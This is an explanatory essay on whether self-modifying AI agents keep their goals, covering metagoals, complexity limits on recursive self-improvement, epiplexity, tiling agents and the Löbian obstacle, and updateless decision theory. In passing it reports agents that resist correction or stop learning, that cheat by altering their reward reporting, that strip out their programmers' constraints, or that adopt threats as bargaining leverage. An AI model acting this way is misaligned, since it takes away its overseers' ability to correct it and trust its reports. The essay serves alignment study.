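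### Limiting the size of each change

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, is more hopeful. The proposal is to give an agent a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. If d measures the distance between two goals, each change has to be smaller than the one before by a factor c, where c is below 1:

d(next goal, current goal) < c · d(current goal, previous goal).

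If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, the later changes are smaller than 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The changes can't total more than 10, so the goal settles. Goertzel applies the same rule to changes in the metagoal and in the way the agent measures distance.

Random disturbances would keep the changes from dying out completely. Goertzel expects a steady, slight trembling, like that of a damped spring that keeps getting small knocks. The argument is semi-formal, with sketches in place of full proofs, and Goertzel lists seven ways it could fail:

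- the metagoal has too little influence on what the agent does;
- noise is too strong;
- rare shocks are very large;
- the distance measure misses something important;
- the agent's behaviour changes in sudden jumps;
- the agent has several stable states and moves between them;
- self-modification gradually finds ways around the metagoal.

A more basic problem is that a goal can settle far from where it began. In the example above, the final goal could be up to ten times as far from the original as the first change took it. Goertzel also relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which applies to processes that bring any two starting points closer together. Under such a process, all starting points lead to the same place. If goals behaved like this, a collector that started with the primes and one that started with every other number would finish with the same goal, and neither would have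 kept its own. The metagoal doesn't require this, since an agent could also slow its changes by staying close to its original goal, but then the theorem would no longer explain why the goal is stable.

Small changes to a goal can also add up. If each rewrite moves the goal by 0.01, 100 rewrites in random directions typically move it by about 0.1, and 100 in the same direction move it by 1. To preserve a goal, an agent has to limit how far each new version is from the original, not just from the previous one.

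Let d_n be the distance from the original goal after n rewrites. Suppose each rewrite multiplies the existing error by at most c and adds at most e of new error:

d_(n+1) ≤ c·d_n + e.

Suppose each rewrite multiplies the existing error by at most c and adds at most e. With c = 0.9 and e = 0.01, an error that starts at 0.1 or less can never exceed 0.1, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. For any c below 1, the limit is e/(1 − c). If c is 1 and e is still 0.01, the existing error need not shrink, and an error that starts at zero can reach 1 after 100 rewrites. If c is 1.1, it can reach 1 after 26. For any c of 1 or more, the error can grow without limit unless the measure of distance has a maximum. The imperfect optimiser has c above 1, since its possible loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, or about 1.11 when γ is 0.9.

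To keep c below 1, a closed agent needs a record of its original goal, because it can't recover bits that its state has lost. The stored copies and resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose would provide one. Goertzel doubts that such safeguards can hold a system at or above human level. He argues that the system's changeable parts will often find ways around its fixed ones, and that AI systems watching each other help only if they have the right motives themselves. His doubts are harder to answer in a competitive world, because Finnveden and colleagues have in mind an institution so dominant that it can do slow, expensive testing and never has to use a system it doesn't understand.

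The collector's weak point is the code that takes the vote. The collector may have good reasons to protect that code, but can rewrite it like any other. After one bad rewrite, the collector's memory could contain three perfect copies of the original goal that no part of the program reads.

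## What long computation can change without adding information

A closed system gains hardly any information by running for a long time, but it can become much more capable. It can also discover things about its own goal that its designers never expected. Several writers have argued that a closed system can't improve itself at all because its complexity can't grow, but they leave out computing time. Computing time also separates the goal changes that need new information from those that need only more computation.

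### The argument that a sealed machine cannot improve

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked the SL4 mailing list for a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside help. The message listed several objections, two of which later writers have repeated. One is that no Turing machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. The other is that an agent able to reliably build or recognise a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

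Mahoney later worked out a formal model, which Yampolskiy describes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. In this model, a goal gives every whole number a score. A program has the goal if more running time never lowers the score of its output and always raises it eventually. One program improves on another if, roughly, both have the goal and the first scores higher in the same time. A self-improving program starts an endless series in which each program writes the next one, which improves on it.

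A trivial program meets this definition if each number's score is the number itself. Version n prints n times the number of steps in its time limit, and it can write a copy of itself with n increased by one.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a series grows no faster than log n. The bound from counting goals gives the same result when applied to programs. Yampolskiy takes the proof to mean that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

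Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, rewrites itself, and can then solve it. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem. It could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually". Suppose the collector lists the primes up to a million by dividing each number by every smaller number until one divides it exactly. That takes about 38 billion divisions, or more than ten hours at a million a second. Then it discovers the method of crossing out the multiples of each prime, which takes a little over two million crossings-out, or about two seconds at the same rate. Both methods fit in a few lines of code, but only the second finishes within an hour. If the task has a one-hour limit, the collector can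 do it only after the discovery. The proof assumes no time limit, so it counts the original collector as already able to do the task and doesn't address the improvement that matters.

The argument by the Twitter user @atroyn rests on prediction. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* quotes most of it:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
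2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
4. To improve itself, a program would therefore have to produce a program more complex than itself.
5. No program can do that.

To support the third step, @atroyn argues that if a simpler program predicted the world equally well, the original's complexity would not have been the minimum for that level of intelligence.

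### Why better does not have to mean more complex

The last step is nearly true, but in the 2008 discussion on SL4, Peter de Blanc gave the counterexample of a machine that copies itself and raises a model number in the copy's memory. Like the counter agent's goals, these machines eventually exceed any fixed complexity, so at least one of them must output something more complex than itself. Thomas McCabe replied that this was correct but irrelevant, because complexity isn't what people care about. A billion PCs are probably not much more complex than one, but they can do far more work.

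The third step is the weak one. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* points out that the relevant complexity is that of a function from observations to predictions. An ideal reasoner's function has a fairly short description, since it needs only a starting set of probabilities and a rule for updating them. A poor reasoner's function can be almost arbitrarily complex and still be worse than the ideal, because its description has to include every mistake the reasoner makes and the situations in which it makes them.

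One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's initial position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and more accurate.

Other commenters suggest a more charitable reading, in which @atroyn's original program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. A better predictor then can't be shorter, and the original can't produce one that is longer by more than a constant. But a program that people wrote is very unlikely to be the shortest of its kind. Even if it were, it might do a lot of what looks like self-improvement before making its prediction.

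Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) had already made the general reply. It describes a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, develops science, builds computers and spreads across galaxies over trillions of years. The history of this civilization still has only 400 bits of complexity, but its mathematicians might be far better than ours. Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that a builder must be as intelligent as what it builds, citing Einstein's mother as a counterexample.

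A closed system's mathematical ability has a limit. No program can correctly decide whether each program halts, for all programs up to a length much greater than its own. This is only an upper limit, so adding complexity doesn't necessarily add ability. A million coin flips would make a machine a million bits more complex without making it any better at mathematics. The limit is also extremely high. Yudkowsky's example of something beyond a closed system is the busy beaver number for 100 states, which is the longest a 100-state Turing machine can run before it halts.

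Outside input would not easily extend what a sealed machine with unlimited time and memory could work out. Such a machine could already write out every experience it might have, along with its own reaction to each. Even if a light in the sky flashed correct answers to questions about whether programs halt, the machine would still need a reason to believe them. Outside input could help a machine with limited time, because someone could give it a proof that it could check but would have taken centuries to find.

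Another commenter on the *Contra Anton* post compares two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. One version has played a single game and the other has played 10^20. Their source code differs by about four characters, which say how many games to play, so their complexities are almost the same. But only one of them is any good at Go, and someone who wants a strong opponent today can't wait for the other to finish training. (AlphaZero makes random choices as it trains, but a deterministic generator could supply them from a short starting number.)

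*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that a program called QZero learned Go without any human games in five months, using only seven graphics processors. It reached about the level of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

### Time as the missing quantity

K does not depend on running time, so it hardly changes when the collector replaces the division method with the crossing-out method, or when AlphaZero plays 10^20 games of Go. Mahoney admitted a related problem in a September 2008 exchange with Denis: his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output would improve if it ran longer.

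Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple way to count what a searcher with limited time has found. A list has n positions, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, has a mark. The whole list determines where the mark is, so it contains log n bits about the mark's position. A searcher who has inspected b positions has, on average,

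log n − ((n − b)/n) · log(n − b)

of those bits, with logarithms to base 2.

With n = 1,024, the list contains 10 bits about the mark's position. Half the time, the searcher finds the mark within 512 inspections and has all 10 bits. Otherwise, the searcher knows only that the mark is among the remaining 512 positions, which is 1 bit. The average after 512 inspections is 5.5 bits.

| Positions inspected | Bits about the mark, on average |
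|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 5.5 |
| 768 | 8 |
| 1,023 | 10 |

The list never changes and no information enters it. Zenil and colleagues use the term *accessible information* for the amount of information that the best procedure could extract within a given computing budget. A larger budget can increase this amount, but never beyond what the data contains. The data-processing inequality sets that limit but does not determine how quickly a computation can approach it.

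A description of a search doesn't make its result available to someone who hasn't yet carried it out. This is true even though a single short program could describe an unlimited search, so that its results are in some sense there from the beginning. The conservation laws still apply to the search as a whole.

A program given more time won't necessarily keep improving. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) imagines a program that speeds up source code and is run on its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. This limit comes from how fast any version of the program can run and has little to do with information.

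Recent work on the speed of self-improvement studies growth rates rather than complexity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises the generation time, which is the time a system takes to complete one round of self-improvement. Capability can grow without bound before a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every round took a month, only twelve would fit into a year, however large the gain from each. If the first round took a month and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two months.

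### Information for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different measure of information, because it is hard to say what AlphaZero learned if computation adds none. The rules of Go and the training algorithm are both short, yet training makes a large network superhuman at the game. Under both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories, what the network learned seems to amount to little information.

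Their measure depends on how much computing the observer can do. Take some data X that comes from a random source, and consider only programs that can model it within a time limit T. Each program P has a length, |P|, and needs a certain number of bits, on average, to encode the data using its own predictions. Choose the program P* with the smallest total,

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The average length of the second part in bits is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much of the data looks random to that observer.

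In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a short rule about their neighbours. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by applying the rule as many times as needed. An observer with less computing time does better to learn which larger objects form and how they move. A model of those objects can be longer than the rule, so the observer can learn more structure than the program that generated the data contains.

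Computation can also produce strings that look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key of k bits into a string of n bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The string's Shannon entropy is only k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n for an observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). They also prove that its epiplexity for such an observer is close to a constant. Both results assume that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

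Proving that highly structured data exists is harder. Their theorem guarantees only epiplexity that grows in proportion to log n, which they describe as far less than the growth seen in some natural data. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular purpose.

How much an observer can learn from a computation also depends on whether it has the code. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from a deterministic simulator, because it receives only the simulated prices and has to infer the patterns in them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, there can be much less structure left to learn.

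Suppose the collector's seed contains a 256-bit key and a pseudorandom generator. At step 5,000, the collector stops collecting primes and fills its goal cells with a million bits from the generator. The new goal's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits, because the key and the generator's code are enough to reproduce it. Anyone who has the seed can confirm this by running the collector again. But a designer who runs a file compressor on the goal string before and after the change will measure growth from almost nothing to about a million bits, which appears to violate the growth bound, and might suspect tampering. Without the key, no feasible test could distinguish the new goal from a million coin flips, so a large apparent gain in goal content is not evidence of outside input.

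### Goals that an agent works out for itself

A pseudorandom goal is an odd one to adopt. More often, an agent changes what it pursues because long computation lets it work out what its existing goal requires.

Subgoals are the simplest case. A collector that wants primes has a reason to look for faster primality tests and to free memory, though neither is part of its goal. Yampolskiy suggests that self-improving systems with different designs will converge on some of the same goals, such as gathering resources and preserving themselves. The information limits allow this convergence, because such subgoals are short and an agent can derive them from almost any final goal.

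Computation can also expose a conflict. Suppose the designers replace the goal string with two written rules. The first is to collect every number given by the formula n² + n + 41, starting from n = 0. The second is never to collect a number that isn't prime. The designers check the first 40 results, find that all are prime, and conclude that the rules agree. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. When the collector reaches this number, it has to break one of its rules.

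If the seed specifies which rule takes priority, the collector can resolve the conflict by itself. If it doesn't, the outcome may depend on an arbitrary detail of the code, such as which rule the program reads first. Finding the conflict doesn't reveal which rule the designers would have preferred.

A short principle can also have surprising consequences. Suppose the designers number the starting patterns of the Game of Life and tell the collector to collect n if pattern n dies out within 10,000 steps. The rule is short, but for many patterns the only practical way to find out whether n should be collected is to run the pattern. Similarly, the consequences of a moral principle such as "count everyone's suffering equally" may take generations of argument to work out.

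Arguably, none of this is a change of goal. The rule about Life patterns determined the answer for every number from the start, and the collector has only found out what the answers are. Someone with the seed and unlimited computing time could have predicted them all. On this view, a collector that learns that 1,681 isn't prime has corrected a mistaken belief about numbers and kept the same goal.

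The opposite answer is based on what the agent acts on. A collector that believed the designers' check would have added 1,681 to its list, but after doing the calculation it refuses. Designers who can't run the whole computation would find this as surprising as a rewritten goal, and it could do as much damage if they had been relying on the old behaviour.

The two answers correspond to different readouts. A readout of the written rules will show no change, while a readout of the collector's current verdict on each number will show a change whenever the collector learns something. Both obey the growth bound, since the verdicts come from the seed. The rules are the better guide to what the designers put in, but someone deciding whether to rely on the collector tomorrow needs to know its verdicts.

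Neither readout shows whether the change is value drift, because that depends on whether the earlier goals justify it. If the seed gives priority to the rule about primes, the collector's original goal justifies leaving out 1,681. If the order of the code decides, neither rule justifies the result. Yampolskiy raises a harder case. He expects that a system that becomes more rational will probably treat its programmers' constraints as biases and remove them. If a constraint conflicts with the system's other goals, removing it might need no new information. The system might call the removal a correction, though the programmers may have considered the constraint the most important part of the goal.

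Yampolskiy therefore asks whether some parts of a self-improving program, such as its encoded goals and the module that checks rewrites, must stay the same in every generation. He compares them to stretches of DNA that related species share almost unchanged. Freezing the two written rules would preserve their text, but the collector could still discover 1,681.

### Whether the argument is stronger for goals than for ability

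A closed system can improve an ability through search if it has a test for that ability, but a test for its designers' values would have to contain those values. Zenil and colleagues note that the rules of Go and formal mathematics stay fixed while the system changes, so it can generate all its own games or proofs and still have an independent test of its progress. In Mahoney's model, every program in the series likewise has the same goal G and can measure its improvement by computing G.

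More time helps a system match its designers' values only if the seed already contains the information in some form. Suppose the designers stored the notebook in the collector's memory, but encrypted it with a random 40-bit key and then threw the key away. The file starts with the designer's name and address, which the collector knows, so it can recognise the right key. At a million keys a second, it will decrypt the notebook in less than 13 days. Until it finds the key, its goal matches the notebook on only about half of the numbers.

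Decryption adds no information about the notebook, because the encrypted file and the known address together already determined its contents. This would still be true with a 128-bit key, but trying every key would take about 10^25 years. If the designers had never stored the file, no amount of computation could recover the contents.

This suggests that the closed-system argument is much stronger for intended values than for mathematical ability. It is no stronger for goals than for some other abilities, such as predicting the world, which also requires particular facts. A sealed machine cannot work out how a stranger's coin landed, just as it cannot work out the designer's taste in numbers. @atroyn's argument is right about predictions of this sort. Yudkowsky similarly says that looking at the stars is good for finding out where you are in the universe, but not for learning new mathematics.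 A commenter on the *Contra Anton* post cites Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex. In another message, Mahoney guessed that the minimum complexity of a self-improving system might include a model of its environment, of unknown size.

Long computation can work out what follows from the seed, such as most of mathematics, but not what the seed leaves open, such as the result of a stranger's coin toss. Goals can be of either kind. If the right values follow from reason alone, as some philosophers have believed, a closed system might reach them by thinking for long enough. If they depend on what particular people happen to care about, the system needs information about those people.

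A good test of ability may not detect a change of goal. In June 2008, Mahoney considered agents that improve by playing chess. An agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play, and the loser dies. He expected this to produce very good players, at least until they had solved chess. He also saw that the random change might affect more than the copy's chess. The copy might no longer accept the rules, and might kill its opponent after losing its queen. It would then survive, and the next copy would inherit its goals.

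## Whether an agent keeps its goal and can trust its successors

The chess players in Mahoney's example change at random, so a new goal can appear without any version choosing it. An agent that plans its own rewrites can predict the effects of a rewrite before making it. The information limits would not prevent an agent that collects primes from inverting its goal string at any step. Whether it would do so on purpose depends on how it evaluates changes to itself.

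Omohundro argued that such an agent would normally refuse. The collector judges the inverted goal by its current goal, and by that standard the inversion leads to the worst possible list. It therefore has a reason to leave its goal alone and to guard it against accidents and other people's edits. Almost any goal gives an agent the same reason, because a later version that wants the same things is more likely to bring them about.

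### Judging a rewrite by the present goal

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that differ on these points. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function to score every step, but predicts its future actions as if rewrites had no effect on them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account how rewrites will change its future actions.

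Suppose the collector finds a prime in half of its steps, earns 1 point for each, and values a point one step later at 0.9 of a point now. Collecting primes forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 points. It could instead rewrite its utility function so that every step earns 1 point whatever happens, and it would then stop collecting.

| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite |
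|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its new scores. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to go on collecting primes either way, so it may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it values the change at half a point for the current step and nothing after that.

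Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its own utility function, every later policy will choose actions that are as good, by that function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof considers one rewrite at a time. If a proposed policy would act worse after some observation, the agent rejects it, because the agent gives every observation some probability and so expects less utility from the proposal than from its present policy. Any policy it adopts acts as well as the old one, so the agent will keep rejecting bad proposals. It can still make rewrites that only save computing time.

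"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its rewrites and judges the future by its current utility function. Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one of the agent's best policies involves no self-modification. That result also holds for an ignorant agent, which does not anticipate the consequences of its rewrites, but such an agent may still damage itself by choosing a different policy that it considers equally good.

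Under the theorem, an agent keeps whatever goal it starts with. If the designers got the goal wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they wanted it to learn its goal gradually, it will prefer to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current utility function. It may also cheat without changing that function, for example by altering the program that reports the result of a chess game. The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, whereas small optimisation errors can compound.

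The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A closed agent receives no observations, so if it is also deterministic, the guarantee covers a single course of events. Suppose the collector works upwards from 1 and knows that its battery will run out long before it reaches 500,000. The upper half of its goal string will never affect what it collects, so it may use those cells as workspace. If the string began as coin flips, overwriting that half would erase about half a million bits of goal content. If someone later replaced the battery, the collector would eventually reach 500,000 and start following whatever was left in those cells.

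### When an agent gains by changing its goal

Omohundro described three exceptions to goal preservation. In the first, the goal is about the agent's own goal. For instance, an agent might want only to maximise the time during which its utility function is zero for everything, and it can't start doing that until it adopts such a function. In the second, the goal takes up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting the parts it doesn't expect to need, like the upper half of the collector's string. In the third, other agents can see the agent's goal, so it may want to change that goal to influence what they do.

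Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this last case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, arguing that an artificial general intelligence could change its goal to become better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail.

For example, suppose a rival can delete 1,000 primes from the collector's list, and the collector would lose another 100 points by retaliating. The rival reads the collector's goal, works out that the collector won't retaliate, and deletes the primes. If the collector first adds a term to its goal that makes revenge worth 200 points, the rival will expect retaliation and leave the list alone. The collector then scores 1,000 points higher by its original goal than it would have if it had kept that goal unchanged.

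The example is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents because Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment's responses don't depend on how the agent has modified itself. In the example, the rival responds directly to the agent's goal. Miller and colleagues think that highly competitive conditions might push such systems towards nearly the same utility function, the one that best influences others. This would conflict with a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

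A closed agent has fewer such opportunities, because nothing a rival does can affect its memory. It could still make the change if it cares about outside events and its seed contains a good model of how others would react. A desire for revenge has a short description, so the growth bound would not prevent the agent from adding one. The change would not count as value drift, because the earlier goal endorses it.

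### Trusting a successor that acts on proof

Everitt and colleagues' agents know what effect each rewrite will have. In practice, an agent can't predict everything a more capable successor will do. If it could predict every move of a better chess program, it could already play as well as that program. Under the *Vingean principle*, which *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, a theory of trust between agents must allow for this limit. An agent has to base its trust in a successor on general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

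Proof could provide that kind of trust. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite. The first rewrite that passes is therefore the best choice available, judged by the machine's goal and axioms. This approach has difficulties when the new version will also act on proofs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to the abstract in Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, tiling agents approve the construction of agents highly similar to themselves, including in their goals. The name comes from the repeating pattern this produces, like tiles on a floor.

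The obstacle appears in a very simple setting.

1. Agent A reasons in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that the goal will hold if A takes it.
2. A considers building B, a faster program with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule for acting.
3. A can't predict which actions B will take, but it knows that T will have proved each of them safe.
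4. To conclude that B's actions really are safe, A needs another premise: if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
5. A acts only on what T proves, so T has to prove this premise about itself.

The last step fails, even though the premise sounds harmless. PA proves that 4 is not prime. Suppose PA also proved that if PA proves "4 is prime", then 4 is prime. PA could then prove that it never proves "4 is prime". Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, PA would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't do that unless it is inconsistent.

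Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence φ. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. If we add the negation of φ to T as a new axiom, the enlarged theory can prove that T doesn't prove φ, which is equivalent to its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

T can therefore prove that its proof of a sentence would guarantee the sentence is true only if it can already prove that sentence. If A could establish this guarantee for the safety of every action B might take, T would prove all of those actions safe, including the disastrous ones. A consistent T can't prove an action safe if it can also show that the action is unsafe, so A can't approve B on these grounds.

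Some upgrades avoid the problem. The collector can prove directly that the crossing-out method lists exactly the primes up to a million, so it doesn't need to trust any future proofs. The obstacle affects successors that choose their own actions by searching for proofs, as a highly capable successor might well do.

### Why the simple way out weakens each generation

Although PA can't prove its own consistency, a stronger theory can. Let T_0 be PA, and form each later theory by adding one axiom to the theory before it:

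T_(n+1) = T_n + "T_n is consistent".

Suppose the goal is that no composite number ever enters the list. If one did enter, T_n could prove it by a finite calculation, so a consistent T_n could not also prove that the goal will hold. An agent that uses T_(n+1) knows that T_n is consistent, so it can trust a successor that acts on proofs in T_n.

But the successor has a weaker theory than its builder. An agent that starts with T_5 can build one with T_4, which can build one with T_3, and so on until the fifth successor has only PA. Its own successor would have to use something weaker still. Starting with T_1,000,000 only delays this, since a system that rewrote itself a thousand times a second would reach PA in less than 17 minutes.

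This loss of strength is almost invisible in description length. A program can print the axioms of T_n if it contains the axioms of PA, a rule for adding consistency statements and the number n. So

K(T_n) ≤ K(PA) + K(n) + O(1).

For n = 1,000,000, K(n) is at most 28 bits. Over a million generations, the agent's theory would become strictly weaker at each step, but the description length of its axioms would fall by at most 28 bits plus a constant, and its goal string could stay the same.

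The growth bound doesn't prevent an agent from strengthening its axioms either. A few lines of code could add "PA is consistent", but the agent has no proof that this would be safe. The opposite axiom, "PA is inconsistent", is just as short. If PA is consistent, adding that axiom wouldn't produce a contradiction, but the resulting theory would prove something false. Like a goal and its reverse, the two axioms differ by only a few bits but lead to very different outcomes. A mathematician who is confident that PA is consistent could settle the choice by putting the consistency axiom in the seed.

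### Proposed repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *parametric polymorphism* lets every generation keep the same theory. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves remains true when κ − 1 replaces κ. The goal must also contain κ, so it becomes "the world will be safe for at least κ steps". After one step, the successor has one fewer step to cover, so the agent can approve a successor with the same axioms.

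According to a comment on the LessWrong post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, these agents consider it possible that they are inconsistent after step κ, but this doesn't affect their decisions because their goal covers nothing after that. This may be less reassuring to someone who wants safety without a time limit.

Another construction avoids losing proof strength but allows endless delay. Suppose an agent's goal is that someone eventually presses a button. It can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way about the next agent, so nobody ever presses the button.

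*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes what the agent has to prove. In its example, each program must accept a chocolate and choose whether to approve a proposed successor. The natural requirement is that every program in every chain of approved successors accepts the chocolate, but Löb's theorem prevents a program from proving this about itself. The revised requirement is that a program accepts the chocolate and approves only successors that provably meet this same requirement.

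A program that approves a successor only after finding such a proof meets the revised requirement, so it can approve an exact copy of itself. It never has to assume that whatever its theory proves is true. An observer who trusts the theory can follow the chain of proofs and conclude that every program will accept the chocolate.

The post calls this repair brittle and notes that someone had suggested it 13 years earlier. The repair doesn't work for a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, because the first program still can't trust its theory in general. The post suggests that a better theory would handle an agent's knowledge of itself properly from the start, making the repair unnecessary.

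### Trust based on probabilities

Agents that act on probabilities may avoid Löb's theorem. Demski and colleagues recount that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch some tiling theorems for such agents. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

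Ordinary expected-utility agents can fail this test even when their goals never change. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). But once the agent has seen heads, paying would only lose it $10, so an ordinary agent will refuse. If it knows about the game in advance, it will therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

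An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays the $10.

One version of UDT chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. The tiling theorem for this version assumes that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how its code works. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so receives the same reward. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has no separate later decision to trust, and no realistic agent could plan for everything at once.

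In the other version, the agent decides one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of pressing red on the other occasion, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red both times and earns $5 instead of $10. Such an agent could gain by rewriting its response on the other occasion.

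The main theorem therefore has to assume that these failures don't occur. It also limits each self-modification to a single response. Under these and several other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows only the procedure that will choose its later actions, not the actions themselves.

Demski and colleagues point out that one assumption is too strong, because it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, before knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimates must be as accurate as if it had already made the choice.

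Real agents, however, don't know everything that follows from their own beliefs. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, improves its estimates the longer it runs. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, which under logical induction can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might produce a more realistic theorem, but haven't proved one.

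In *understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modification as a special class of actions that always work as intended, while the second allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the strong assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by up to ε, its preference for modifying itself can't exceed ε, so the proof doesn't amplify the error. Under further conditions, the average error falls to zero as the agent learns from the rewards it receives. A closed agent could learn this way only from rewards it can compute itself, such as points for correct proofs. The result also needs assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, unless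 the agent accepts a less than optimal outcome or is required to explore.

Few decision theories pass this kind of test. *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for help with the research, treats that as an advantage, because the test rules out many theories that might otherwise look good. It also expresses the hope that sufficiently realistic theorems could guide people in building systems they can trust.

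### Checking that no goal content has gone

An agent worried about losing its goal might try to measure the goal's complexity K before and after each rewrite. No program can compute K for every string, but an agent that acts on proof could look for a proof in each case. By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, however, for every consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that T can't prove K(x) > L for any specific string x. L is at most about the complexity of T plus a constant.

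The argument resembles Berry's paradox. Suppose a program that lists all the theorems of T takes 10,000 bits. With another 500 bits of instructions, it could search the list until it found a theorem stating that K(x) > 20,000 for some particular x, and then print that x. This 10,500-bit program would print a string that, according to T, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. T could also prove that the program prints x, so T would contradict itself. A consistent T therefore has no such theorem.

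With this T, the collector can't prove that its coin-flip goal has more than 20,000 bits of content, though it almost certainly has about a million. If a rewrite replaced the string with another complicated-looking one, the collector couldn't prove that the new string exceeded 20,000 bits either. Proving that a goal is simple can be much easier, because any short program that prints the goal is a proof.

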